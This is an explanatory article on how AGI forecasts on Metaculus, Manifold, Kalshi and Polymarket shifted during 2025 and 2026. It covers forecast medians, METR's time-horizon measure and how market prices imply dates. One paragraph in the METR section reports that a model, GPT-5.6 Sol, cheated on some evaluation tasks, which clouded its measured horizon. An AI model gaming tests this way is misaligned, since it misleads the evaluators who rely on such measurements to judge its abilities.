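# How AGI forecasts on Metaculus and other platforms moved during 2025

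## What an AGI forecast states, and the events of 2025 that forecasters reacted to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people on most or all cognitive tasks. Forecasts of when it will arrive come from public websites such as Metaculus, where anyone can register and assign probabilities to future events, and from betting markets, expert surveys and individual researchers. During 2025, many of these forecasts first moved earlier, after OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are language models trained, by rewarding correct results, to work through a problem at length before answering. The forecasts then moved later by one to four years. In 2026, most of them moved earlier again.

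### Dates and probabilities

Someone who says "AGI in 2032" almost always has a probability distribution in mind, with some chance for each year and usually some chance that AGI comes very late or never. Here is an invented forecast, made on 1 January 2025.

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 6% | 8% |
| 2027 | 12% | 20% |
| 2028 | 10% | 30% |
| 2029 | 8% | 38% |
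| 2030 | 6% | 44% |
| 2031 | 4% | 48% |
| 2032 | 4% | 52% |
| 2033–2040 | 20% (2.5% a year) | 72% |
| 2041–2050 | 10% (1% a year) | 82% |
| after 2050, or never | 18% | 100% |

The mode, or modal year, is the most likely single year, here 2027. The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here during 2032. The quartiles are the dates by which it reaches 25% and 75%, here 2028 and 2043, so half of the probability lies between them. The forecast has no average date because it includes the possibility that AGI never arrives.

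The mode falls five years before the median because the distribution has a long tail on the late side. This forecaster could honestly write a story in which AGI arrives in 2027, the most likely year, while giving only a 20% chance that it arrives by the end of that year. When the forecaster publishes the median, readers who mistook 2027 for it will think the forecaster has changed position.

The median also moves easily in this forecast, because each year around it holds so little probability. If the forecaster shifts five percentage points from 2028 to the last row, the median jumps from 2032 to 2034, while the mode stays the same. Suppose instead that 2025, 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. The 20% assigned to those years drops out, the remaining probabilities scale up to total 100%, and the median becomes 2036. A forecast can therefore lengthen (its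 median can move later) without any bad news about AI, so it helps to look at the years remaining, meaning the median date minus the date of the forecast. In this example they barely change, from seven and a half to a little over eight.

### What counts as AGI

The definition of AGI can shift a forecast date by more than most forecasters' changes of mind do. The harder of the two main Metaculus questions includes robotics, since the system must be able to assemble a model car. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses a working definition that requires no physical abilities, "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2025 it also forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system that fully automates the coding work of an AI company and need not be good at anything else.

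If the invented forecaster had the cognitive definition in mind, the same person could also put the median for the coder at 2029 and the median for expert-level AI with skilled robot hands at 2037. These forecasts are consistent, because a machine that does all cognitive work can also write code, so the coder cannot come later than that machine, and adding robotics can only delay the date. But anyone who compared the two dates without the definitions would mistake the eight-year gap for a disagreement about the same event.

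With real definitions, meeting one doesn't always imply meeting another. The Metaculus question is a short list of tests, and a system might pass them all while falling well short of experts at tasks such as running a laboratory. So it isn't obvious whether AI should be expected to pass the tests or match experts first. The safest comparison is between two forecasts from the same source on the same wording.

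### Who is forecasting

On an open platform, anyone can enter a forecast, and the site publishes an aggregate. On a prediction market such as Manifold, Kalshi or Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. In an expert panel, researchers periodically ask a fixed group of people the same questions. Named individuals also publish their own dates, usually with reasons, though they sometimes change their definition of AGI between forecasts.

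The median forecast of an open crowd can change when people join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. A fixed panel mostly avoids this problem. If five forecasters have medians of 2028, 2030, 2032, 2040 and 2050, the crowd's median is 2032. If two newcomers join with 2027 and 2029, it drops to 2030. When enthusiasts leave, the median moves later. Following individuals avoids the problem, but the sample is tiny and self-selected.

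### METR's time horizon

Much of the argument over AGI dates in 2025 relied on one measurement, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced that March. AI systems soon score near the maximum on ordinary benchmarks, and scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed human working time as a common unit.

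METR first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the short tasks, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about 3 seconds. One of the long tasks, writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, takes 8 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks it relied on researchers' estimates.

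AI agents (models equipped with tools, working through many steps with little human help) then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. Each attempt counted as a success or a failure. Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, and for each agent METR fitted a curve to that decline:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the agent has an even chance of success, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, and Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter. With a ratio of five, a model with a one-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% chance of success on a 12-minute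 task and a 20% chance on a 5-hour task.

The last step is to plot horizons against release dates. The horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, 95% interval 166 to 240) from GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of 2 seconds, to the models of early 2025.

In January 2026 METR revised its method (METR, 2026). It enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and moved to different testing software. These are the horizons of the main 2025 models before and after the revision, in minutes, with 95% intervals.

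| Model | Company | Original method | January 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 173 (81–411) | no new figure in January |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

(Kwa and colleagues give yet another figure for o3, 110 minutes, which is a fair indication of how firm any single value is.)

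The original column is the right one for judging the forecasts of 2025, because it shows the estimates forecasters had at the time. In September 2025, GPT-5's time horizon was estimated at a little over two hours, whereas METR's later estimate is three and a half hours.

The revision also changed the slope. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. METR traced this to higher estimates for recent models and lower ones for old models, including drops of 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. It thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so part of the faster trend comes from METR's choice of tasks. That choice doesn't explain all of it, because the trend already looked faster well before the revision. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates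 from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, against 185 in 2024 and roughly 210 historically.

Extrapolations depend heavily on whether horizons double every seven months or every four. They triple in a year at the slower rate and grow eightfold at the faster one. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of a little over five hours in November 2025, about five doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. Horizons would reach that length in October 2028 if they doubled every seven months and in July 2027 if they doubled every four.

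### What the horizon leaves out

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about five hours; AI agents usually finish them much faster. In the notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project, so a model with a five-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in an afternoon. When Kwa and colleagues tested contractors and AI agents on some of METR's own maintenance work, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, and the agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict.

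The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models did worse on messier tasks, although they seemed to improve at a similar rate. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin adds that coding is only part of AI research, and a shrinking part of the work of AI company staff as models take it over. He also points out that, of the tasks near its 50% horizon, a model completes about a third every time, a third sometimes and a third never. Repeated attempts help only with the middle group.

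The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, though individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the curve on 228 tasks and 26 models and found a complication for the trend itself. Tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold rise. GPT-4 stood at about 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour in early 2025. If Fithian is right, some of the growth between them required little improvement in ability, but the rise during 2025, from one hour to about five, was entirely above that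 easy range.

### Where the measure stands in late 2026

In 2026 the tasks became too easy to measure the newest models precisely. As early as February, a progress report by METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also began to affect the estimates more. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the newest horizons by up to 20%; the January figures above predate the correction. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

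Cheating made time horizons even harder to estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules on some tasks in June, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists three estimates for it, none of which METR endorsed: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR drops those runs, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results, from a new task suite, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now completes tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind those figures are estimates. METR also added tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did less well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon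 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such task, in which models had to design new evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though the best recent models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above" it.

People disagree about how far all this carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at 80% success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. The gap is serious, but Naam used extrapolated horizons rather than measured ones. And if the companies' figures reflect the speed of their own experienced staff, the 5-to-18-fold advantage of insiders could explain a good share of the gap.

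### The calendar

- 20 December 2024: OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, o1. It scored far above earlier models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. The public release came on 16 April 2025.
- 19 March 2025: METR published its time-horizon paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had the longest horizon, about an hour.
- 3 April 2025: The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and superintelligence follows within a few years.
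- 7 August 2025: OpenAI released GPT-5, which combined its quick chat models and its slower reasoning models in one product.
- 24 November 2025: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Over the following month, as Wiblin recounts, tens of thousands of programmers found that they could hand it whole projects. METR added its horizon to the chart on 19 December.

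## The two Metaculus AGI questions and how their medians moved

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, and people who quote "the Metaculus forecast" usually mean one of them. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020), dates from January 2020 and lists four tests for a single AI system. Anthony is the username of Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the site. The harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Metaculus, 2020), followed in August 2020. Forecasters call them the weak and strong questions, and both are still open.

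### What a system has to do

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, an entry in an online reference work on AI risk, preserves the strong question as it stood in February 2026. One system has to meet four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio. The test is "adversarial", meaning that the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour humans and to expose the machine.
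- With suitable robot hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, a kit from around 2021, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Only its first answer to each problem counts, and the program has to pass every test case.

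One successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the car. Metaculus' administrators decide whether the Turing test was well designed. The system also has to be "unified", so that a developer can't qualify by combining four specialised programs. For example, it should be able to explain its exam answers or describe its progress on the car.

The weak question has the same rule about a unified system, but its tests are ones that a typical college graduate would find easy:

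- It passes a text-only Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer runs.
- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
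- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explores all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

So the weak question involves no robot, no programming and no hostile judges with two hours to spend.

### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

Each forecaster draws a probability distribution over dates. In its FAQ, Metaculus explains how it turns these into one "community prediction". It keeps only the latest forecast from each person and ranks them from the oldest, number 1, to the newest. Forecast number $n$ then gets the weight

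$$w(n) \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

Metaculus blends the distributions using these weights and takes the published median and quartiles from the blend. By default, it excludes bot forecasts.

The formula heavily favours recent forecasts. With 1,900 forecasts standing, the newest 59 or so carry half of the total weight, the newest 190 carry nine tenths, and the oldest 1,000 together carry about five millionths. Metaculus' rule of thumb is that about $\sqrt{N}$ people have to forecast or revise to change the prediction substantially on a question with $N$ forecasters, which is about 44 people here.

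The median mostly reflects the opinions of the few dozen people who visited the question last, so "1,900 forecasters expect AGI in 2030" is a misleading way to describe it. It can therefore change quickly in response to news, but it can also fluctuate. Between 26 February and 15 March 2026, the strong median moved seven months earlier while nobody commented on the question.

### The strong question from late 2024 to late 2026

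Most of the figures below are from Metaculus. Those for the start of 2025 and for January 2026 are from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded on 29 January 2026. The March 2026 figure is from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The middle column gives the quartiles, where known.

| Date of forecast | Median | Quartiles | Years remaining | Source |
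|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | July 2027 – April 2043 | 7.0 | Metaculus |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | | 6.5 | Wiblin |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 – April 2038 | 5.1 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 – June 2045 | 7.6 | Anthony |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | | 7.8 | Wiblin |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | | 7.1 | Longterm Wiki |
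| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | | 6.5 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 – June 2041 | 6.7 | Metaculus |
| July or October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 – October 2036 | 4.0–4.3 | Metaculus |
| After 10 November 2026 | 15 April 2030 | | 3.4 | Metaculus |

The median was still falling when 2025 began. It dropped another 15 months, from July 2031 to April 2030, by 22 February, then rose 3.6 years to November 2033. The usual summary of the year leaves out this low point because it compares only the second row with the fifth. Wiblin, for example, correctly gives the two dates as July 2031 and November 2033 but calls the change an extension of two and a half years, when it is closer to two and a third.

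The first reading in the table comes two days after OpenAI announced o3. Within two months, the median date had moved 21 months earlier. It moved later at some point in the eight months between the February and October readings, and slightly later still by January.

Nearly all of this movement reversed in the second half of 2026. The latest median, 15 April 2030, is eleven days later than the one from February 2025. Because 21 months passed between the two forecasts, the expected wait for AGI fell from 5.1 years to 3.4, the shortest in the table.

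The listing for the next-to-last reading has two date stamps, 26 July and 26 October 2026, and October seems somewhat likelier. The weak question gained 65 comments after 20 June. If they all came by late July, people were posting about eight times as often as over the previous eight months, whereas an October date requires only about twice the earlier pace. The weak question's lower quartile in the same listing, 23 September 2026, would make more sense in July, when that date was still in the future. This is only slight evidence, because a neighbouring question, about a Manhattan-style government project to build AGI, had a lower quartile of 10 July, which had passed under either stamp. The years remaining come to about four in either case.

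All these movements are small compared with the uncertainty in any single forecast. In February 2025 the quartiles were more than eleven years apart, and every median in the table falls between the quartiles of every forecast that has them. The spread narrowed between October 2025 and June 2026. The median moved by only four months, but the lower quartile moved five months later and the upper quartile moved four years earlier. Forecasters now thought AGI was less likely to arrive before 2029 and also less likely to take until the 2040s.

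The swing was also small compared with an earlier one on the same question. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the strong median had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within about a year.

### The weak question

| Date of forecast | Median | Quartiles | Years remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | September 2025 – October 2029 | 1.9 | Metaculus |
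| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | | 2.0 | Anthony |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 – March 2032 | 2.0 | Metaculus |
| July or October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 – November 2029 | 0.9–1.1 | Metaculus |

Over the 508 days between the first and third readings, the median date for weak AGI moved 560 days later, so it stayed about two years away. It then moved almost ten months earlier, at about the same time as the median date for strong AGI also moved earlier.

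### How much of the lengthening was the calendar

A median moves later when time passes without the event happening, as the invented forecast in the previous section did. We can use the February 2025 quartiles to estimate how much of the strong question's 3.6-year shift came from this alone.

Forecasters then gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by 10 October 2026. If that 25% was spread evenly over the intervening months, about 14 percentage points fell before the end of January 2026. Once those months had passed without AGI, a consistent forecaster would drop the 14 points and scale up the rest, moving the median to the date at which the old cumulative probability reached 57%. The old cumulative probability was 50% for April 2030 and 75% for April 2038, so a straight line between them reaches 57% in mid-2032. Forecasts usually give less probability to each later year, so the new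 median would probably be a little earlier, perhaps late 2031.

Forecasters should have lengthened their timelines by about 1.5 to 2.3 years, roughly half of the actual increase, even if all they learned in 2025 was that AGI hadn't arrived. The remaining one to two years could reflect a real change of mind about AI, a change in who was forecasting, or both.

The same calculation gives a surprising result for the weak question. The January 2025 forecast had put more than a quarter of its probability before 30 October of that year. Dropping it should have moved the median to some time in the first half of 2028, or shortly after. The actual median in October was 17 October 2027. Forecasters had lengthened by ten months when the calendar alone called for at least fourteen, so if anything they had become slightly more optimistic about the easy tests during the months in which they turned pessimistic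 about the hard ones. (Some of them may simply not have revised. An old forecast keeps its probability on dates that have already gone by, which holds the median down.)

The passage of time can't make a median earlier, so the 2026 fall from February 2033 to April 2030 came entirely from new forecasts.

### Robots, old forecasts and newcomers

The robotics condition surely makes the strong median later than it would otherwise be. It is less clear that the condition made the median move, because it stayed the same throughout and could have had that effect only if forecasters changed their views about robots.

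As a rough comparison, the strong median of 22 February 2025 was 3.3 years later than the weak median of 28 January. By October the gap had grown to 5.7 years, and in the later of the two joint readings from 2026 it was down to 3.2. Most of the 2025 lengthening therefore came from something the strong question requires and the weak one doesn't. That could be robotic assembly or the adversarial Turing test, in which a machine has to stay convincing for two hours against people looking for its weak spots. It's impossible to tell from the medians how much each contributed. The exam and coding scores are unlikely explanations, because OpenAI's o1 already scored above 90% on MMLU in 2024 and coding was where models improved most visibly in 2025.

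By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of a question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. The strong question runs from August 2020 to December 2199, so 10% of its lifetime is about 18 years, and no forecast on it is old enough to be withdrawn this way. A forecast from 2021 therefore remains active even if the forecaster has lost interest in the question.

Abandoned forecasts hardly matter, because the weighting has already reduced their influence to almost nothing. They also couldn't have caused the lengthening, since their dates never change. If nobody had revised, the median would have stayed at April 2030 and the years remaining would have shrunk as time passed. Old forecasts can delay the response to news when few people visit, because the weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. If only 30 people forecast in a quiet spring, forecasts from the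 winter still count for a lot. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* looked for this kind of lag across the site and found a small amount on the largest questions. The correlation between one movement and the next was roughly 0.1, judged by eye, so a median that has just moved is slightly more likely to keep moving in the same direction.

Newcomers are harder to rule out as a cause of the fall. The strong question had 1,437 forecasters on 22 December 2024 and 1,499 on 22 February 2025. The 62 newcomers were about 4% of the total, but they would have held about 56% of the weight if they had all forecast after the existing members made their last revisions. Many existing members must also have revised after o3, so the newcomers' actual weight was smaller. It could still have been large enough to explain a good part of the fall if excitement over reasoning models had drawn them to the site.

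The same applies to the rise. About 300 more people had joined by October 2025, easily enough to dominate the weighted average if the earlier forecasters stayed away. Settling this would require following the same accounts through the year, which the published medians don't allow. The best evidence that changing membership wasn't the only cause comes from outside Metaculus. Wiblin notes that *AI 2027*, the work of a small group of named people, also pushed its dates back by one to two years after a correction to its model. Newcomers may have exaggerated the swing on Metaculus, but people who had been forecasting all along were making a similar shift.

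### The reasons on the question page

Forecasters on Metaculus don't have to explain their forecasts, and most don't. In its first six years, the strong question drew about 1,900 forecasters and 686 comments. Under the median, the site also shows "key factors", which are short statements that users propose and vote on. Each is labeled with its effect on the date.

On the strong question, a Chinese war with Taiwan had by far the most votes of any factor in early 2026, with 84 in March. Strong US government regulation of AI companies had 52, a funding collapse after an AI bubble had 16, and the arrival of AI agents that can reliably carry out more than 50 steps in a row had 10. On the weak question in October 2025, the Taiwan factor had the most votes with 27, followed by an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna with 22.

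According to the site's labels, a war over Taiwan, strict regulation and a funding collapse would all make AGI come earlier, while reliable agents and long-term contracts for computing power would delay it. Nearly anyone would argue the opposite. The label is clearly wrong for one factor, "Someone solves the alignment problem" (finding out how to make AI reliably do what people intend). The user who proposed it added in brackets that timelines should be shorter with it, yet the label reads "later". Other labels make sense, such as "earlier" for fewer delays over power grids and permits. The site may invert some of the labels on date questions, or users may have misread what they were voting on.

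The votes can't explain why the median moved in 2025, because most of the factors are events that might happen one day, and hardly any of them had happened. Only one of the twelve factors Metaculus displayed in late 2026 is a dated piece of evidence, the AI Futures Project's forecast update of 10 November, which argued that an "intelligence explosion" would come in 2027 after all. It is labelled "hastens". None of the twelve mentions robots, even though the question can't resolve until a machine has built a model car. This suggests that many forecasters answer the headline question and pay little attention to the resolution criteria. If so, robotics affects the median less than the criteria imply.

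Wiblin offers an explanation that fits the timing, attributing the longer timelines mainly to disappointment over how far the gains from reasoning models would extend and how long they could continue.

### How well the questions measure AGI

The strong question could resolve before or after AGI arrives. A system that did every kind of desk work better than human experts would not count until it had also been shown controlling a robot to assemble a model Ferrari. The title also requires an announcement, so the question could resolve months after a company built such a system.

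Conversely, a system might pass all four tests and still not be AGI. A Manifold user raised this worry in the prediction market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, giving the example of a rigid model that can't develop truly new abilities of its own. The market's outcome depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that resolves the Metaculus question AGI. Traders put the chance that the creator will say it isn't AGI at 76%. Only seven people traded, so that figure is very weak evidence, but the objection is sound. Two of the four tests are exams from 2020 and 2021, and today's models pass exams of that sort without being able to replace the people who take them.

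In practice, the Turing test and the model car task are the remaining requirements. Both need somebody to organise an event under conditions that Metaculus' administrators accept, and AI companies have no strong commercial reason to do so. The forecast therefore depends partly on how likely anyone is to organise these events.

This problem is worse for the weak question. Its limit of ten SAT exams in the training data made sense in 2020, when researchers still trained systems for particular tests. Companies now train models on a large share of the public internet, which contains far more than ten SAT exams, so a model that gets every question right may be ineligible, and outsiders can't check. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, and no company markets a model on its ability to explore 24 rooms in a video game from 1984. In the second half of 2026, forecasters still expected to wait about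 a year for a machine to do these things under the question's rules, even though AI agents were already completing software projects that take a professional days. The steady two-year wait of 2025 therefore looks much less like a judgment about AI, since forecasters had good reason to think that models could already do most of what the question asks but that nobody would prove it soon.

The strong question is the better guide, but it is more useful for tracking the direction and rough size of changes in opinion than for predicting when AGI will arrive.

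## Prediction markets: Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket

Metaculus forecasters give a probability distribution over dates. Most prediction markets are based on yes-or-no questions, so a median date has to be estimated from several prices. Manifold users bet a play currency called mana (Ṁ), while traders on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which uses cryptocurrency, bet real money. Manifold's main series is about when AGI will exist, but the Kalshi and Polymarket contracts are about whether OpenAI will announce that it has built AGI.

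### Reading a median from yearly prices

Manifold user RemNi opened a separate AGI market for each year. *Will we get AGI before 2026?* resolves YES if someone creates and publicly announces AGI before 1 January 2026. RemNi described AGI as a system that can in theory do any intellectual task a human can, including learning quickly and from experience. The system doesn't need a robot body. The markets for later years, up to "before 2048", use the same criteria.

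Each price is a running total. In February 2025, traders gave AGI a 14% chance of arriving that year, a 47% chance before 2028 and a 57% chance before 2029. So 10 percentage points belonged to 2028 itself, and the total would reach 50% after three of them. If those ten points are spread evenly over the year, that happens in about April 2028. In general, if $F(y)$ is the price for "before year $y$" and the total reaches 50% during year $y$,

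$$\text{median} = y + \frac{50\% - F(y)}{F(y+1) - F(y)}$$

This median was two years earlier than the strong Metaculus median of the same month.

| Date of prices | Before 2026 | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2029 | Before 2030 | Implied median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 14% | | 47% | 57% | | April 2028 |
| Early April 2025 | 4% | 15% | 25% | 50% | 58% | 1 January 2029 |
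| About 10 April 2025 | 5% | 19% | 34% | 52% | 65% | Late November 2028 |
| May 2025 | | 18% | | | | |
| Autumn 2025 | 1.1% | | | 26% | | After 2028 |
| February 2026 | | 5% | | | | |
| Spring 2026 | | | 15% | 29% | | After 2028 |

Individual prices are noisy. In about a week in April, the price in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* rose from 25% to 34%. *AI 2027* came out around that time and may have attracted buyers. Some prices were also inconsistent. On about 10 April, traders gave AGI a higher chance of arriving before 2038 (79%) than before 2039 (78%). Anyone could have locked in a profit by betting on both markets, but it would have been only a few mana and not payable until the late 2030s.

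By autumn 2025 the price in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* had halved to 26%, which puts the median well past 2028. The median is the date by which another 24 points, about a third of the remaining 74%, are added. In April, traders had put a third of the post-2028 probability before mid-2031. If the autumn probability was spread over the years after 2028 in the same way, the median was roughly mid-2031, about three years later than in February.

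Manifold's forecast may have moved further. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported around the end of 2025 that Manifold traders thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after 2036, though that figure may refer to the site's Turing-test market.

By spring 2026 Manifold traders had raised the price for 2029 slightly, to 29%. A price with a fixed deadline should fall gradually while nothing happens, so the rise implies a slightly earlier forecast for AGI. The same rough method gives a median around the start of 2031. Only 27 people had joined the market since autumn, so the rise is weak evidence of a change in opinion. It also came before the large fall in the Metaculus medians in the second half of 2026.

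### Why Manifold's prices fell

The passage of time explains little of the 2025 fall in the price for "before 2029". In February that price was 57%, including 14% for 2025. Removing the 14% and scaling up the rest gives 43/86, or 50%, so a year without AGI should have lowered the price from 57% to 50%. Traders had lowered it to 26% before the year ended. On the strong Metaculus question, the passage of time accounted for about half of the lengthening in timelines.

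Traders discussed the fall in the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*. One blamed hype, which was very high after OpenAI announced o3 and faded once people tried newer models such as GPT-5, mostly without the most expensive settings. The same trader then noticed that the price had started falling before o3's release in April 2025. Someone else suggested that the price fell because RemNi, who was going to resolve the market, had deleted their account. That left the decision to Manifold's moderators, whom traders expected to be more conservative.

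I'd expect both to be right, about different months.

Manifold's price for 2025 fell from 14% in February to 5% by mid-March, while traders argued about how to settle the markets after RemNi's departure. One trader moved it from 10% to 5% with a single bet of Ṁ4,000, only four times what the site gives each new user for free. But the price for "before 2029" was still about 50% in April, and the price for "before 2027" was still 18% in May. Those prices collapsed later, when traders had known about the moderators for months, so disappointment with the models of mid-2025 better explains the collapse.

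The criteria also changed on 2 November 2025, when a moderator tied the series to another Manifold market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*. If that market resolves No, the yearly market does too, but a Yes only prompts a closer examination. The linked market focuses on "drop-in remote workers", meaning AI that employers would generally prefer to a human for remote jobs. Its creator calls the definition a work in progress and warns people not to trade yet, but also trades in the market.

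The same person helps moderate the yearly series and disclosed on Manifold that they had bet heavily on No. RemNi's description requires learning quickly from experience, and some traders objected that a remote worker could do its job without that. Prices from spring 2026 therefore refer to a slightly different event than those from February 2025.

### The Turing-test market

Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI system can pass a demanding adversarial Turing test. About 1,100 people have traded in it, several times as many as in any of the yearly markets above, and it supplies the date for the countdown clock on Manifold's AI page.

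The headline year is a mean, although it is described as a median. One trader noticed that the headline was 2031 while the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which implies a median no later than 2029. On Manifold, the mean was 2031 in April 2025 and 2034 in May. Two readings taken between autumn 2025 and spring 2026 were 2038 (on Manifold) and 2046.

The 2046 figure is hard to take literally as a forecast of AGI. The last option, 2049, also covers all later years, so a mean of 2046 implies a probability below 20% for the years up to 2028. Traders in the yearly series gave those years 26% to 29%. A likely reason for the gap is that nobody has scheduled a suitable test, and AI companies train their models not to deceive people. In spring 2025 traders shared an experiment in which participants judged GPT-4.5 to be the real person 73% of the time, but the conversations lasted only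 five minutes.

### Betting on an OpenAI announcement

In January 2025, rumours spread online that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to calm them (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). A month later, Polymarket traders still gave a 27% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025, and Kalshi traders gave 24%.

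OpenAI made no such announcement, so both bets lost. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, lists 1,000 traders and a volume of $358,000 for the 2025 market. In the last trades, a Yes share that would have paid a dollar cost 0.1 cents. Traders had bet more, $907,000, on the 2024 version, which also resolved No. According to PolyCoach's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*, the most successful account made $47,000 by betting against an announcement.

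The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The February 2025 prices score as follows:

| Market | Probability of Yes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | 27% | 0.073 |
| Kalshi, OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | 24% | 0.058 |
| Manifold, AGI arrives in 2025 | 14% | 0.020 |

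Manifold has the best score, but it was forecasting a different event, and a lower probability always scores better when the answer is No. A single outcome is also weak evidence about which forecaster is better. Someone who gave the announcement a 1% chance gave No a 99% chance, and someone who gave it 27% gave No a 73% chance, so the actual No favours the first forecaster by only 1.4 to 1.

Expectations for the coming year fell. Drew gives the chance of an announcement in 2026 as 11–15% on Kalshi and Polymarket, about half of what traders had given 2025 the previous February. Longer-dated prices rose. PredictStreet's *The Race to Singularity*, a syndicated article from February 2026, put Kalshi's price for an announcement before 2030 at 42%, up 10 points in six months.

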